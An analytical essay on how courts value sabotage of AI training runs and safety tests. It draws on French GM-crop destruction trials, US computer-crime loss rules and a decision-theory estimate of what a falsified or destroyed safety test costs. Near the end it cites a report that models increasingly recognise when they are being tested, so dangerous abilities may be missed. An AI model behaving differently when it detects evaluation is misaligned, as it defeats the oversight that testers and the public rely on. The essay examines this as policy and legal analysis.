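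A prosecutor could face the same difficulty if penalties for attacking AI compute depended on what it was used for. A server hall may switch from serving customers to running safety tests in an afternoon, whereas a maize plot stays commercial or experimental all season.

The other important case was a vine trial at Colmar in Alsace. INRA, the national agricultural research institute, was testing whether GM rootstocks could protect vines from fanleaf virus, which is spread by worms in the soil and often kills the plant. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes a plot planted in 2005 with 1,588 vines, 70 of them on GM rootstocks. INRA designed the trial with a local committee whose members mostly opposed GM crops. At the committee's request, it removed all the flowers and buried a membrane to contain the worms. During the 2008 Senate debate,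 Jacques Muller pointed out that nobody had thought of pulling up the Colmar vines, and argued that discussion worked better than repression.

In September 2009 a man sawed the tops off genetically modified vines in an INRA field trial. The roots survived, so INRA could graft new tops onto them, much as a developer can resume a training run from a saved checkpoint. According to Noisette (2011), in *VIGNES OGM*, an appeal court gave him a one-month suspended prison sentence and a €2,000 fine, in addition to damages. By then the trial had ended, because in August 2010 a group of 65 activists, by Lemaire and colleagues' count, had torn up the vines in a way that made regrafting impossible.

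In October 2011 the Colmar criminal court gave first offenders suspended two-month prison sentences and ordered repeat offenders to pay €1,200 each. The activists paid the damages, which they didn't contest, but appealed against their convictions. *FRANCE* (Noisette, 2015) describes the appeal in detail. On 14 May 2014 the Colmar appeal court acquitted all 54 defendants of destroying the plot. The offence applies only to authorised crops, and the judges held that the ministry's authorisation was unlawful because INRA's application had claimed the trial was safe without proper evidence. They convicted the activists of trespass but imposed no penalty.

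The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, partly overturned that ruling on 5 May 2015. It held that the appeal judges had not adequately explained why the permit was unlawful, or why they had disregarded the advice of the official biotechnology council. A third set of judges, in Nancy, then heard the case. According to Noisette (2019), in *Vigne OGM*, the prosecutor asked them to treat the attack as ordinary damage to someone else's property, which would have made the permit largely irrelevant. On 6 June 2019, almost nine years after the attack, the Nancy court held that the permit had been valid and found the activists guilty, but excused them from punishment.

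Because the legislature had made the permit part of the offence, the defendants could defend themselves by challenging INRA's paperwork. A law that gave extra protection only to officially approved AI safety tests would allow the same defence. A saboteur could argue that the regulator had approved the test without enough evidence, and the court would have to examine the test's design before convicting him.

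### Why the French trials cannot show whether the penalty worked

French field trials of GM plants ended soon afterwards. Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, quote an agriculture ministry report saying that the last trial was in 2013 and that nobody had applied to run one since. The law still permits such trials, but Ricroch and colleagues regard them as banned in practice.

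It is unclear whether the special offence reduced attacks. It didn't deter the people who attacked the plots near Poitiers or at Colmar, but nobody knows how many others considered an attack and decided against it, or how many attacks would have happened under the old law. The lack of attacks after 2013 can't show that the penalty succeeded either, because no trials were left to destroy.

The conviction figures don't help much. The justice ministry's reply to Hetzel's *Question écrite n° 55468* gives 84 convictions for destroying commercial GM plots in 2010 and none afterwards. For research plots it gives one in 2011 and eight in 2012, and those eight are probably the Poitiers defendants. A single mass trial can account for most of a year's convictions. In January 2010, for example, a Versailles court convicted 58 people over one attack in 2007 (Noisette 2010, *Procès de Versailles : les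 Faucheurs d'OGM n'ont pas été relaxés en appel*). The number of convictions also depends on how many attackers the police identify and how long the courts take.

The expected punishment may not even have risen. The maximum prison term for a group fell, and sentences were far below both the old and new maximums. Most of the defendants at Versailles, whose attack predated the law, received a suspended three-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. The first offenders at Colmar were initially given suspended two-month sentences but in the end received no penalty.

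Several other things changed at about the same time. The public register made plots easier to find. France suspended the growing of its only commercial GM maize early in 2008, which left fewer commercial fields to compare with the research plots. Some activists turned to crops outside the special offence. In July 2010 about 100 people attacked sunflowers that breeders had altered by mutation, according to Inf'OGM, and prosecutors charged only three people. The GM penalties may have pushed activists towards other targets, or activists may have switched because few GM crops remained.

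The activists were also unusual offenders. At Colmar they acted in daylight with their faces uncovered, and they wanted a trial because they hoped a court would accept their reasons. A heavier sentence might have given them more publicity. The threat of prison may have a different effect on an engineer who secretly changes a test score and hopes to keep his job.

Why the trials disappeared is also disputed. Bernard Carayon, the deputy who put the question to the agriculture ministry in 2010, claimed that companies were moving their trials abroad because they feared uprooting. INRA's president blamed the activists for paralysing public research, but one of the institute's trade unions disagreed. Carayon also complained that public funding for GM plants had stopped in 2007, before the special offence existed. Germany's trials ended in 2017, which Ricroch and colleagues attribute to a political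 choice, and Italy's stopped as public opposition led funders to withdraw. Sabotage probably contributed to the end of the French trials, but similar trials also ended in countries that had neither France's law nor the same series of events.

A useful study would compare the change in attacks per plot after 2008, for research and commercial crops, with the trend in a neighbouring country whose penalties didn't change. The French figures don't allow this because they include neither the number of attacks nor the number of plots at risk each year.

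### Protest and security research

Critics of broad infrastructure laws object that such laws turn minor protest offences into serious crimes. The ALEC draft, for example, would make it a felony to knowingly deface critical infrastructure without permission, and it would treat every data centre as critical infrastructure. Somebody who painted a slogan on a data centre's outside wall could therefore face a felony charge even if the computers ran normally. The draft also restricts drone surveillance of "industrial processes", so a journalist who flew a drone over the site to film its gas turbines might commit a misdemeanour.

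The drafters reply that they don't intend to punish lawful dissent. They state in the opening findings that peaceful advocacy, journalism, labour activity and authorised security research should not become crimes merely because they take place near critical infrastructure. Under a later clause, protest or civil disobedience doesn't prove terrorist intent without evidence of the specific intent and the prohibited conduct.

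Neither passage would help the person with the paint. Judges use findings as guidance, but findings don't usually create a defence, and the later clause concerns only the extra penalty for terrorism. According to its introduction, the draft includes "exceptions", and one of its definitions refers to a Section 14, but the text stops at Section 12. The drafters may have meant to include stronger protections and left them out.

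The same draft protects security researchers better. Its offence of technological interference requires malice, such as an intention to cause harm or to gain an unlawful benefit. Someone who finds a flaw in a data centre's door system and reports it to the operator wouldn't normally meet that test, even if they had no permission to look. Maryland's act protects researchers less, because its exemption for scientific work and testing covers only the possession of ransomware. Entering a system without permission was already an offence there, but a researcher who accidentally disrupted critical infrastructure by doing so could now face ten years in prison. Under H.R. 3278, the same mistake might carry a sentence of at least 30 years.

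France's ministers and courts were blunter with protesters. In its reply to Vanneste, the justice ministry described uprooting crops as delinquency rather than democratic expression. In 2002 the Cour de cassation upheld a six-month prison sentence for Bové over the destruction of GM rice. The lower court had reasoned that he and his co-defendants had many other ways to make themselves heard, according to *Des militants anti glyphosate épargnés en première instance* (2021). The Cour de cassation rejected the defence of necessity again in 2004 and 2007. Even the Colmar judges who acquitted the activists in 2014 rejected the claim that the vines posed an imminent danger.

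These rulings rebut the claim that protesters may destroy property, but they do not address the complaint that one kind of property gets special treatment. *Projet de loi : consécration du droit à contaminer* (Furet, 2008) records the objection that a separate offence for GM crops breached equality before the law. During the 2008 debate, Senator Marie-Christine Blandin complained that the majority had voted for especially heavy penalties for destroying GM crops while refusing specific penalties for contaminating other people's fields.

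A legislature can avoid much of the problem of punishing minor protest too heavily by reserving the heavier penalty for serious damage or danger, rather than applying it to every offence at a data centre. Painting a data centre's wall would then remain ordinary criminal damage, and a trespasser who only held up a banner would face the same charge as at any other business.

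## How courts count the loss from sabotage

A law that reserves heavier penalties for serious damage needs a way to measure damage, and American courts mostly measure it in money. They may have to calculate the loss from one act of computer sabotage four times: to decide whether the offence is a felony, to work out the recommended sentence, to order restitution and to settle a civil claim. Each calculation follows different rules, so the four figures can differ.

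### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts

Section 1030(e)(11) of Title 18, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Computer Crimes* (2025), defines loss under the Act in two parts. The first covers "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage, and restoring data or systems. The second covers lost revenue, other costs and "consequential damages incurred because of interruption of service".

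Courts readily count response and restoration costs because the first part lists them and a company can usually prove them with invoices and timesheets. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the defendant argued that the hours salaried staff spent repairing his damage were not a loss, since his former employer would have paid them anyway. The court counted the hours, seeing no reason for the result to depend on whether a victim used salaried employees or outside contractors.

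Lost revenue appears only in the second part, so the victim has to show that the attack interrupted a service and that the interruption caused the loss. Some defendants have argued that response costs must meet the same condition. In *Dice Corporation v. Bold Technologies LTD*, heard in the Eastern District of Michigan, the parties disputed whether the "and" between the two parts joined them into a single test. *Courts Disagree on Meaning of “Interruption of Service” When Determining Loss* describes a split among district courts on this question. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the stricter reading in *Brown Jordan International v. Carmicle* (2017), and that reading is now the minority view. Under it, a victim of silent corruption could not count any of the cost of repairing a model that never stopped running.

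The Act doesn't define "interruption of service". When a server hall fails on the service day, customers plainly lose a service. On the training day there are no customers, so the developer would have to argue that the cluster provides a service to its own engineers. That argument seems reasonable, since the definition of loss doesn't require the service to be for outsiders.

The U.S. Supreme Court also discussed loss in *Van Buren v. United States*, although the case was about access. The Court observed that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and fit poorly with the misuse of information that an employee was allowed to see. An altered checkpoint is a corrupted file, so its owner has a strong claim. But the law firm Jenner & Block's *SCOTUS Limits the Reach of the CFFA* suggests that the reasoning may limit civil damages to harm from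 the intrusion itself, excluding harm from later misuse of the information obtained. A court that took this approach might also exclude the cost of replacing a secret test set that an intruder had copied but not altered.

### From the felony threshold to the sentence

The first figure only has to reach the Act's felony threshold, a loss of $5,000 within a year. A jury must find this beyond reasonable doubt, but appeal courts defer to its finding. When Patricia Fowler argued that prosecutors had failed to prove a loss above $5,000, the Eleventh Circuit (2011) drew all reasonable inferences in favour of the verdict and upheld her conviction.

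The second figure has more effect on the sentence. Guideline 2B1.1 starts at level 6 for most computer-damage offences and adds levels according to the loss, which the judge determines, normally on the balance of probabilities. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the loss thresholds to reflect inflation since 2014, effective 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervened. Under the amended table, a loss above $9,000 adds two levels, where the old threshold was $6,500. The increase reaches 14 levels above $750,000, 20 above $15 million and 30 above $750 million.

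The guideline uses the actual loss or the intended loss, whichever is greater. In *United States v. Kirilyuk*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the defendant's argument that "loss" unambiguously meant actual loss. By then, the Commission had moved the rule on intended loss from its commentary into the guideline itself, which weakens that argument in newer cases. The rule matters when sabotage fails. If a colleague finds a malicious program before it runs, the actual loss may be a few hours' work, but the judge can use the damage its author intended.

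When judges calculate actual loss, they normally count only financial harm that the offender could reasonably have foreseen. The guideline's notes make an exception for offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where the costs in the Act's definition of loss count even if the offender could not have foreseen them. An intruder therefore can't reduce his sentence by showing that he didn't know how expensive AI chips were.

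### An interrupted training run

Suppose a developer is training a model on 10,000 chips that each cost $3 an hour, or $30,000 an hour in total. The developer saves a checkpoint every four hours. An attacker shuts down the cooling two hours after a checkpoint, and the cluster is idle for a day. Staff spend 800 hours responding, at $100 an hour. These prices are invented to illustrate the method.

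| Cost | Amount | Does it count as loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating two hours of training | $60,000 | Yes, as restoration |
| Staff time | $80,000 | Yes, as response and restoration |
| Cluster idle for 24 hours | $720,000 | If the attack interrupted a service |
| Sales lost because the model is late | $5 million | If the attack interrupted a service and the developer can prove the figure |

The first two costs come to $140,000, which adds six levels under the new table. Intentional damage adds another four, so the attacker reaches level 16, where the recommended range for a first offender is 21 to 27 months in prison. Under the old table, $140,000 would have added eight levels and produced a range of 27 to 33 months.

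If the judge accepts that the attack interrupted a service, the cost of the idle cluster raises the loss to $860,000 and the range to 51–63 months. The definition's wording on interruption of service can therefore more than double the recommended sentence. Including the lost sales would raise the loss to $5.86 million and the range to 78–97 months, but this is the weakest part of the claim because nobody has yet bought the model and the launch might have been delayed for other reasons.

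The two sides can also dispute the price per chip-hour. A developer that rents its chips can show the court its bill. If the developer owns them, the defence can argue that repeating two hours' work costs only the electricity and the wear on the machines, perhaps $1 per chip-hour. The developer would answer that it lost two hours in which the chips could have done other work, and that the rental price is the best measure of what those hours were worth.

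The loss depends heavily on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. An attack at a random moment destroys, on average, half the work between one checkpoint and the next. Repeating that work costs the number of chips, times the price per chip-hour, times half the interval. The next table adds the $80,000 of staff time in each case but leaves out the idle machines and lost sales.

| Situation | Training repeated | Loss | Levels added for loss | Recommended months |
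|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint every hour | 30 minutes | $95,000 | 6 | 21–27 |
| Checkpoint every four hours | 2 hours | $140,000 | 6 | 21–27 |
| Checkpoint every day | 12 hours | $440,000 | 12 | 41–51 |
| Silent corruption found after 30 days | 720 hours | $21.68 million | 20 | 97–120 |

Someone who attacks a developer that saves checkpoints daily therefore faces almost twice the sentence of someone who does the same to a developer that saves more often. The first attacker's lawyer could object that the Act counts only "reasonable" costs, and that a company running a $30,000-an-hour cluster should save its work more than once a day. Considering intended loss can reduce the difference between the two sentences. If the attacker meant to destroy a $40 million training run and didn't know about the checkpoints, a judge could use $40 million as the loss even though the developer lost only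 half an hour of work.

Silent corruption is expensive because the developer may have to discard everything built on the corrupted file. In the last row, the saboteur alters the model on the first day and nobody notices for a month. The guideline range would be 97 to 121 months, but the ten-year maximum for the offence limits it to 120. The saboteur would have a weak argument that the victim should have found the change sooner, because he hid it. The loss depends, however, on whether the developer must repeat all the training. If a few days' extra training would repair the model, the rest of the $21.68 million is not a reasonable cost of restoring it. A lower price for computing would also reduce the loss. At $1 per chip-hour, a full repeat would bring it to about $7.3 million, and the range would be 78 to 97 months.

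### Why harm to the public barely counts

Suppose an employee changes a fail to a pass on a safety test, and repeating the test and checking the records costs $8,000. That loss is enough for a felony but below the first step of the loss table. The employee is at level 10, where the recommended range is six to 12 months, even if the false score led managers to release a dangerous model to millions of people.

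The danger isn't a cost that a victim has paid, and it arises because the managers relied on the score, while service was never interrupted. The guideline limits loss to financial harm, so fear, damaged reputations and other non-economic harms don't count either. In 2026 the Commission considered giving non-economic harms a role, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026), but it didn't vote on the proposal. The Commission's examples were emotional trauma, damage to reputation or credit rating, and invasion of privacy, none of which closely resembles the loss of a safety warning.

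Public danger can affect the sentence in other ways. The guideline adds two levels for a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury, and sets a minimum of level 14. If the prosecutor could prove that risk, the employee's range would rise to 15 to 21 months, still far below the range for silently corrupting a training run. A judge can also impose a sentence above the recommended range.

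The guideline has another increase for offences with ten or more victims, but exposure to a risk is unlikely to make someone a victim. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Oriyomi Aloba* (2025), the trial judge had counted perhaps 500 employees of the Los Angeles Superior Court as victims. The appeal judges rejected the increase because he hadn't explained how any of them had suffered harm, although they upheld his figures for loss and restitution. It would be even harder to count the users of a model that might be dangerous as victims.

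The lawyer Jennifer Granick argues that sentences for computer crime depend too heavily on the cost of investigation and repair, and too little on harms that are hard to price, such as invasions of privacy. She also points out that victims want critical systems running again and better protected, while the legal definition of loss is based on the cost of restoring the old ones. A developer that rebuilds its entire test system after an attack would have to separate the cost of repairing the old system from the cost of improving it.

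The U.S. Sentencing Commission defends loss as a measure of both the seriousness of an offence and the offender's guilt. A money figure also lets judges compare very different crimes without deciding how important each victim's work was. But the Commission doesn't rely on loss everywhere. For certain kinds of identity theft, it sets a minimum offence level of 12, partly because harm to a person's reputation or credit rating may be impossible to quantify. For insider trading, it uses the offender's gain because the victims and their losses are so hard to identify. A minimum level would suit a falsified safety test better than a measure based on gain, since the employee may have gained nothing.

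### Restitution and the civil claim

Restitution is usually smaller than the guideline loss. Federal law generally requires it for property offences with identifiable victims, but the court can order only the kinds of payment the statutes allow. For damaged property, this is mainly the value the owner lost. The developer should recover the $60,000 cost of repeating the training, but it would struggle to recover the $5 million in lost sales.

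In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also excluded the cost of a private investigation that the victim had chosen to conduct. Sergio Lagos had defrauded a lender, General Electric Capital Corporation, which spent almost $5 million on its own investigation and on the bankruptcy proceedings that followed. The restitution law covers certain expenses of taking part in "the investigation or prosecution of the offense". The justices unanimously held that this meant government investigations and criminal proceedings, so Lagos didn't have to repay the lender's costs. They left open whether the answer would be different if the government had asked the lender to investigate.

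An AI developer will nearly always investigate before it calls the police, because it doesn't yet know whether the problem is sabotage or a bug. After *Lagos*, the fees of the outside experts it hires to find out are hard to recover through restitution, although they count towards the felony threshold and the guideline loss. The developer could argue that finding the last clean checkpoint is part of the repair. That argument is stronger for the fees of engineers who restored the model than for those of lawyers who interviewed the suspect.

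A judge can also decline to order restitution for a property offence if working out the cause or amount of the loss would complicate or prolong sentencing too much. A dispute between experts over whether a model needed 30 days of retraining could easily do that.

The developer can then sue under the Act for compensation and for a court order to stop the conduct, provided the attack caused one of the listed harms. *Lagos* doesn't apply to civil claims, so reasonable investigation costs can count, but claims for lost business still face the interruption rule. Older cases can mislead on this. In a 2001 dispute between two travel companies, the First Circuit described how a trial court had counted lost business and damaged goodwill as loss, along with the cost of checking the victim's systems. That dispute began before Congress wrote the present definition. A developer can also sue under state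 law, for example for breach of an employment contract, where the Act's definition doesn't apply. But few employees could pay $21 million under either law.

### The price of a ruined experiment

Congress has written a more generous rule for research on animals. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, in the U.S. Code's *Force, violence, and threats involving animal enterprises*, applies to someone who uses interstate travel or communications with the aim of damaging or interfering with a laboratory or other enterprise that uses animals. The person must also intentionally damage property or make someone fear death or serious injury.

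The Act's definition of economic damage includes "the costs of repeating an interrupted or invalidated experiment", as well as lost profits and the replacement of records. The word "invalidated" covers an experiment that finished but gave a worthless result, so the victim doesn't have to show an interruption of service. A court can also order the offender to pay the reasonable cost of repeating the experiment, which avoids some of the difficulty with ordinary restitution.

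Economic damage also determines the maximum sentence. If nobody is hurt or put in fear, the maximum is one year in prison for damage of up to $10,000, five years for up to $100,000, ten years for up to $1 million, and 20 years for anything above that. On this scale, the interrupted training run, with $140,000 of damage, would carry up to ten years, and the month of silent corruption up to 20. The falsified safety test would carry at most one year, because it costs $8,000 to repeat. A rule based on the cost of repeating research works well when that cost is close to what the research was worth, but it understates the loss when a cheap test would have prevented a very expensive mistake.

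The U.S. Congress passed the *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006) with the stated purpose of helping the Justice Department prosecute "animal enterprise terror". Civil liberties lawyers, including the Center for Constitutional Rights, objected that it called property damage terrorism and might deter lawful protest. They worried particularly about the Act's treatment of lost profits, since protest campaigns are often meant to reduce a company's business. But the Act exempts lawful boycotts and peaceful demonstrations that the First Amendment protects, and lost profits affect only the penalty and restitution, after the prosecutor has proved the offence.

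Courts have mostly upheld the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, but in the three cases below they didn't have to decide how much a ruined experiment was worth. In *United States v. Buddenberg* (2010), a federal judge in California dismissed charges against four activists who had protested at researchers' homes, because the indictment didn't explain what they had done that was criminal, but he didn't strike down the law. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), the First Circuit dismissed a challenge by five activists who said the Act had made them afraid to protest, because they had no plans to do anything it prohibited and their fear of prosecution was speculative. The defendants in *United States v. Johnson* (2017) had released about 2,000 mink from a fur farm. The Seventh Circuit rejected their arguments that the Act was too broad and too vague, and that the terrorism label was unfair.

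U.S. federal sentencing rules on archaeological sites show how a court could value lost scientific information. Someone who digs up a protected site may steal a pot worth very little but destroy the evidence around it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission therefore counts the site's "archaeological value", which is what it would have cost to retrieve the scientific information before the offence, including the research design, fieldwork, laboratory analysis and reports. The judge needs only a reasonable estimate, and the rule applies even when nobody can repeat the excavation. For an AI safety test, the equivalent would be the full cost of designing the questions, running the model, checking the answers and writing the report. That would usually be much more than the cost of the chip time, especially if an attacker had destroyed a secret test set that took specialists a year to write.

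In 2011, a French court compensated the research institute INRA for scientific harm as well as material damage after activists tore up its genetically modified vines at Colmar. According to Noisette, the court awarded €50,000 for scientific harm, €3,000 for material damage, €4,000 for legal costs and a symbolic euro for moral harm. The total was about a tenth of the €540,000 that INRA had claimed. The activists did not appeal against the award, partly because they feared that a higher court would increase it, so no appeal court examined whether €50,000 was fair compensation for the lost research.

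## What a lost or falsified test result is worth

The US Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act counts the cost of repeating a ruined experiment, but that cost can be very different from what the result was worth to the people who needed it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to estimate that worth by comparing how well a decision turns out, on average, with and without the result. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information.

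### The formula

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) set out the method for managers who could pay for an experiment before choosing what to do. Five years later the engineer Ronald Howard used similar reasoning to ask how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. A safety test is similar, since the developer spends time and money to learn about a model before deciding whether to release it.

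To calculate the value, take each result the test could give and find the decision that would then have the best average outcome. Multiply that outcome by the probability of the result, and add up the answers for all the results. Then subtract the average outcome of the best decision available without the test. In symbols:

V = Σ P(z) × maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | z] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Here z is a test result, P(z) is its probability, a is a decision, such as releasing the model, and θ is the model's true condition. The gain or loss from making decision a when the condition is θ is u(a, θ). E means the average over everything still unknown, "| z" means "given the result z", and maxₐ means choosing the decision with the highest average. Σ means the sum over all possible results.

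Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that a result has no value if it leaves the original choice unchanged, so a test that could not change any decision is worth nothing, however much it cost. Someone who understands an honest result can always ignore it, so its value to them can't be negative on average. A falsified result can have a negative average value because the person relying on it doesn't know to ignore it.

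### A model that may be dangerous

The figures in this example are invented, and the sums are in millions of dollars. A developer has finished a model with a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. Releasing a sound model gains 80, releasing a flawed one costs 1,000, and holding the model back gains 0. The developer's test flags 90% of flawed models but also 5% of sound ones.

Without the test, releasing the model is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −28 on average. Holding it back is worth 0, so the managers hold it back.

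With the test, there is an 85.5% chance that the model is sound and passes (0.9 × 0.95), and a 1% chance that it is flawed and passes (0.1 × 0.1). If the managers release the model only when it passes, the plan is worth 0.855 × 80 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 58.4. They are right to hold back a flagged model, since two-thirds of flagged models are flawed. Without the test, their best choice is worth 0, so the test is worth 58.4. A perfect test would be worth 72, because the managers would release every sound model and no flawed ones.

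Suppose a saboteur attacks the test. If the developer can repeat it for 5, including the cost of the delay, the attack costs 5. If the developer can't repeat it, the managers hold the model back and lose the whole 58.4. If the saboteur rigs the scoring software to rate every model "safe", the managers release the model whether or not it is safe. They expect at least 58.4 but get −28 on average, so the attack costs 58.4 + 28 = 86.4.

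| What happens to the test | What the managers do | Average outcome | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release after a pass | 58.4 | – |
| Destroyed, then repeated for 5 | Release after a pass | 53.4 | 5 |
| Destroyed for good | Hold back | 0 | 58.4 |
| Falsified to read "safe" | Release | −28 | 86.4 |

The figure of 86.4 applies to someone who rigs the software before anyone knows the result. Usually the rigging makes no difference, because the model would have passed anyway. An employee who sees a fail and changes it to a pass does far more harm on average, because the model has a two-in-three chance of being flawed. Releasing it instead of holding it back causes an expected loss of ⅔ × 1,000 − ⅓ × 80 = 640.

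These figures are averages over possible outcomes, but a court usually sees only the actual one. If the employee's model turns out to be sound, his crime has earned the company 80. If it is flawed, he has helped to cause a loss of 1,000. To use the figure of 640, a court has to accept that exposing people to a risk is a harm in itself, even if no loss follows.

### The developer's loss and everyone else's

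The example so far has the developer bearing the whole cost of a flawed release, but in practice much of it would fall on users and third parties. Suppose the developer would bear only 100 of the 1,000, through lawsuits and lost customers, and still keep the whole gain of 80 from a sound release.

The developer would now release the model untested, because doing so is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62 to it. The plan with the test is worth 0.855 × 80 − 0.01 × 100 = 67.4 to it, so the test is worth only 5.4 to the developer. For society as a whole, an untested release is still worth −28 and the tested plan is still worth 58.4, so the test is worth 86.4.

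Destroying the test can then do as much harm as falsifying it, because the developer releases the model either way. Whether the developer repeats the test first depends on the price. If a repeat costs $5 million, the developer will just about pay, since the result is worth $5.4 million to it. If it costs $6 million, the developer would rather release the model untested, and the extra $1 million in price leads to a public loss of $86.4 million. Making the developer bear most of the harm isn't enough to prevent this. Even if it had to pay $700 million of the $1 billion in harm, releasing the model untested would still be worth $2 million to it, so it would go ahead if a repeat was impossible or too expensive.

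In American courts, the main loss under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be the 5 spent on repeating the test, which is close to the developer's 5.4. The figures are close because a company won't willingly spend more on a repeat than the result is worth to it. What it spends therefore doesn't measure how much the result was worth to anyone else.

If the developer decides not to repeat the test, there may be no invoice for a repeat, and the court can then count only the cost of the investigation. The recorded loss could therefore be lowest in the cases most dangerous to the public. A legal duty to test before release would make the developer pay for a repeat even if it cost more than 5.4.

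### Too few testers

The example assumes that somebody is available to repeat the test, which was often doubtful in 2026. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

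These short deadlines are fairly new. In 2025 The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, compared six months of testing for OpenAI's GPT-4 with a few days for its later model o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which may explain part of the difference but can't explain some of the problems that outside testers describe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap, and reach the cap before they have finished.

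An attack on the third day of a four-day test may leave too little time to repeat the test before the launch, even if the chips cost almost nothing. The managers could postpone the launch, but someone would have to persuade them to do so.

There are also few people to do the work. NPR quotes an estimate that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the groups that the largest American developers have turned to as small, mostly non-profit and without stable funding. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of these groups to work inside the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months.

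Suppose an attacker destroyed the last month of that team's records. Repeating the month would cost about $96,000 in wages at $100 an hour. But while the same six people repeat their work on OpenAI's model, they can't test someone else's. If that other test would have been worth 58.4 and now doesn't happen, the total loss is 58.4 plus the wages, and most of it falls on a company and a public that have no connection with the case. A court that counts only the wages would leave out the value of the test that didn't happen.

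Some test materials are hard to replace at any price. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test of hacking ability, in which models would have to find serious unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If an intruder published the flaws, software companies would repair them and the test would be useless.

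### Disputed probabilities

The most serious objection to the method is that nobody knows whether the chance of a flaw is 10%. The next table shows how the results change when only that chance varies. It assumes that the developer bears all the harm and can't repeat the test.

| Chance of a flaw | Decision without the test | Loss if the test is destroyed | Loss if it is falsified to read "safe" |
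|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Release | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | Release | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 10% | Hold back | 58.4 | 86.4 |
| 20% | Hold back | 40.8 | 176.8 |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of being unsound before it is tested, the test is worthless, because even a flagged model would probably be sound and the managers would release it anyway. The loss from falsifying the test grows 35-fold as that chance rises from 1% to 20%. Experts on the two sides of a trial could easily disagree by that much, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

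Some of the probabilities are easier to estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a new model would misbehave after release by having it write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The estimates were informative when compared with the new model's behaviour after release. The method also worked with public collections of conversations, so an expert witness might be able to use it without the developer's private records.

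The method is much less help with grave but rare dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the underlying rates for such dangers as "contested and largely unmeasured". Yet these are the dangers that would justify a figure as high as 1,000.

The accuracy of the test can also be disputed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. In the example, if the test caught fewer than about 32% of flawed models instead of 90%, even a pass would not justify a release. The managers would hold the model back whatever the result, so an attacker who destroyed the test would remove nothing of value to that decision.

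### Tests that would not have changed anything

A defence lawyer would look for evidence that the managers had already decided whether to release the model. If they had fixed the launch date and would have ignored a fail, or if they had already cancelled the model, the test result was worthless for that decision.

Sometimes a test is too weak to change the decision. Kaur calculates how much testers learn from trying 520 prompts and seeing no harmful answers. Suppose a flawed model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a sound model to one in 2,000. The clean result then reduces the odds of a flaw by less than a quarter. In the worked example, the chance of a flaw would fall from 10% to 7.9%. But release makes sense only below 7.4%, so the managers would still hold the model back.

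By Kaur's calculation, one attempt with a method that draws harmful output from 90% of flawed models and only 10% of sound ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The number of prompts or hours of chip time is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker has destroyed, since a skilled tester's notes from one afternoon could be worth more than a week of automatic scoring.

The argument that a test would have changed nothing also has limits, because releasing a model and holding it back are rarely the only choices. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. A test may have determined which questions a model refuses to answer even if it did not affect the release date.

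Extra safeguards can also reduce the loss when a test result is missing. Suppose the developer could spend 20 to make any model safe, flawed or not. Without a test, it could add the safeguards and gain 60. With the test, it would add them only to flagged models, and this approach would be worth 66.5. The test would then be worth only 6.5, compared with 58.4 when the only alternative was to hold the model back.

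### Doubt about earlier results

A falsified test can also destroy the value of tests that the saboteur never touched. Suppose a developer finds that its scoring software was rigged but can't tell when. Ten earlier models passed tests scored by the same software. Perhaps only one of those results is false, but the developer doesn't know which, and repeating all ten tests would cost 50.

The developer should repeat any test that has more than about a 6% chance of being corrupt. Relying on a pass that rigged software produced costs 86.4 on average, so a 6% chance of such a pass carries an average cost of about 5, the same as a repeat. For models already on sale, a repeat can only prevent future harm.

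This is probably the easiest kind of informational harm to prove. Checking old results is a way of assessing the damage, and American courts count the cost of that assessment as loss. The defence can object that the developer checked more than it needed to. Hashes that narrow down when the tampering happened would reduce the number of tests to repeat and leave less room for that objection.

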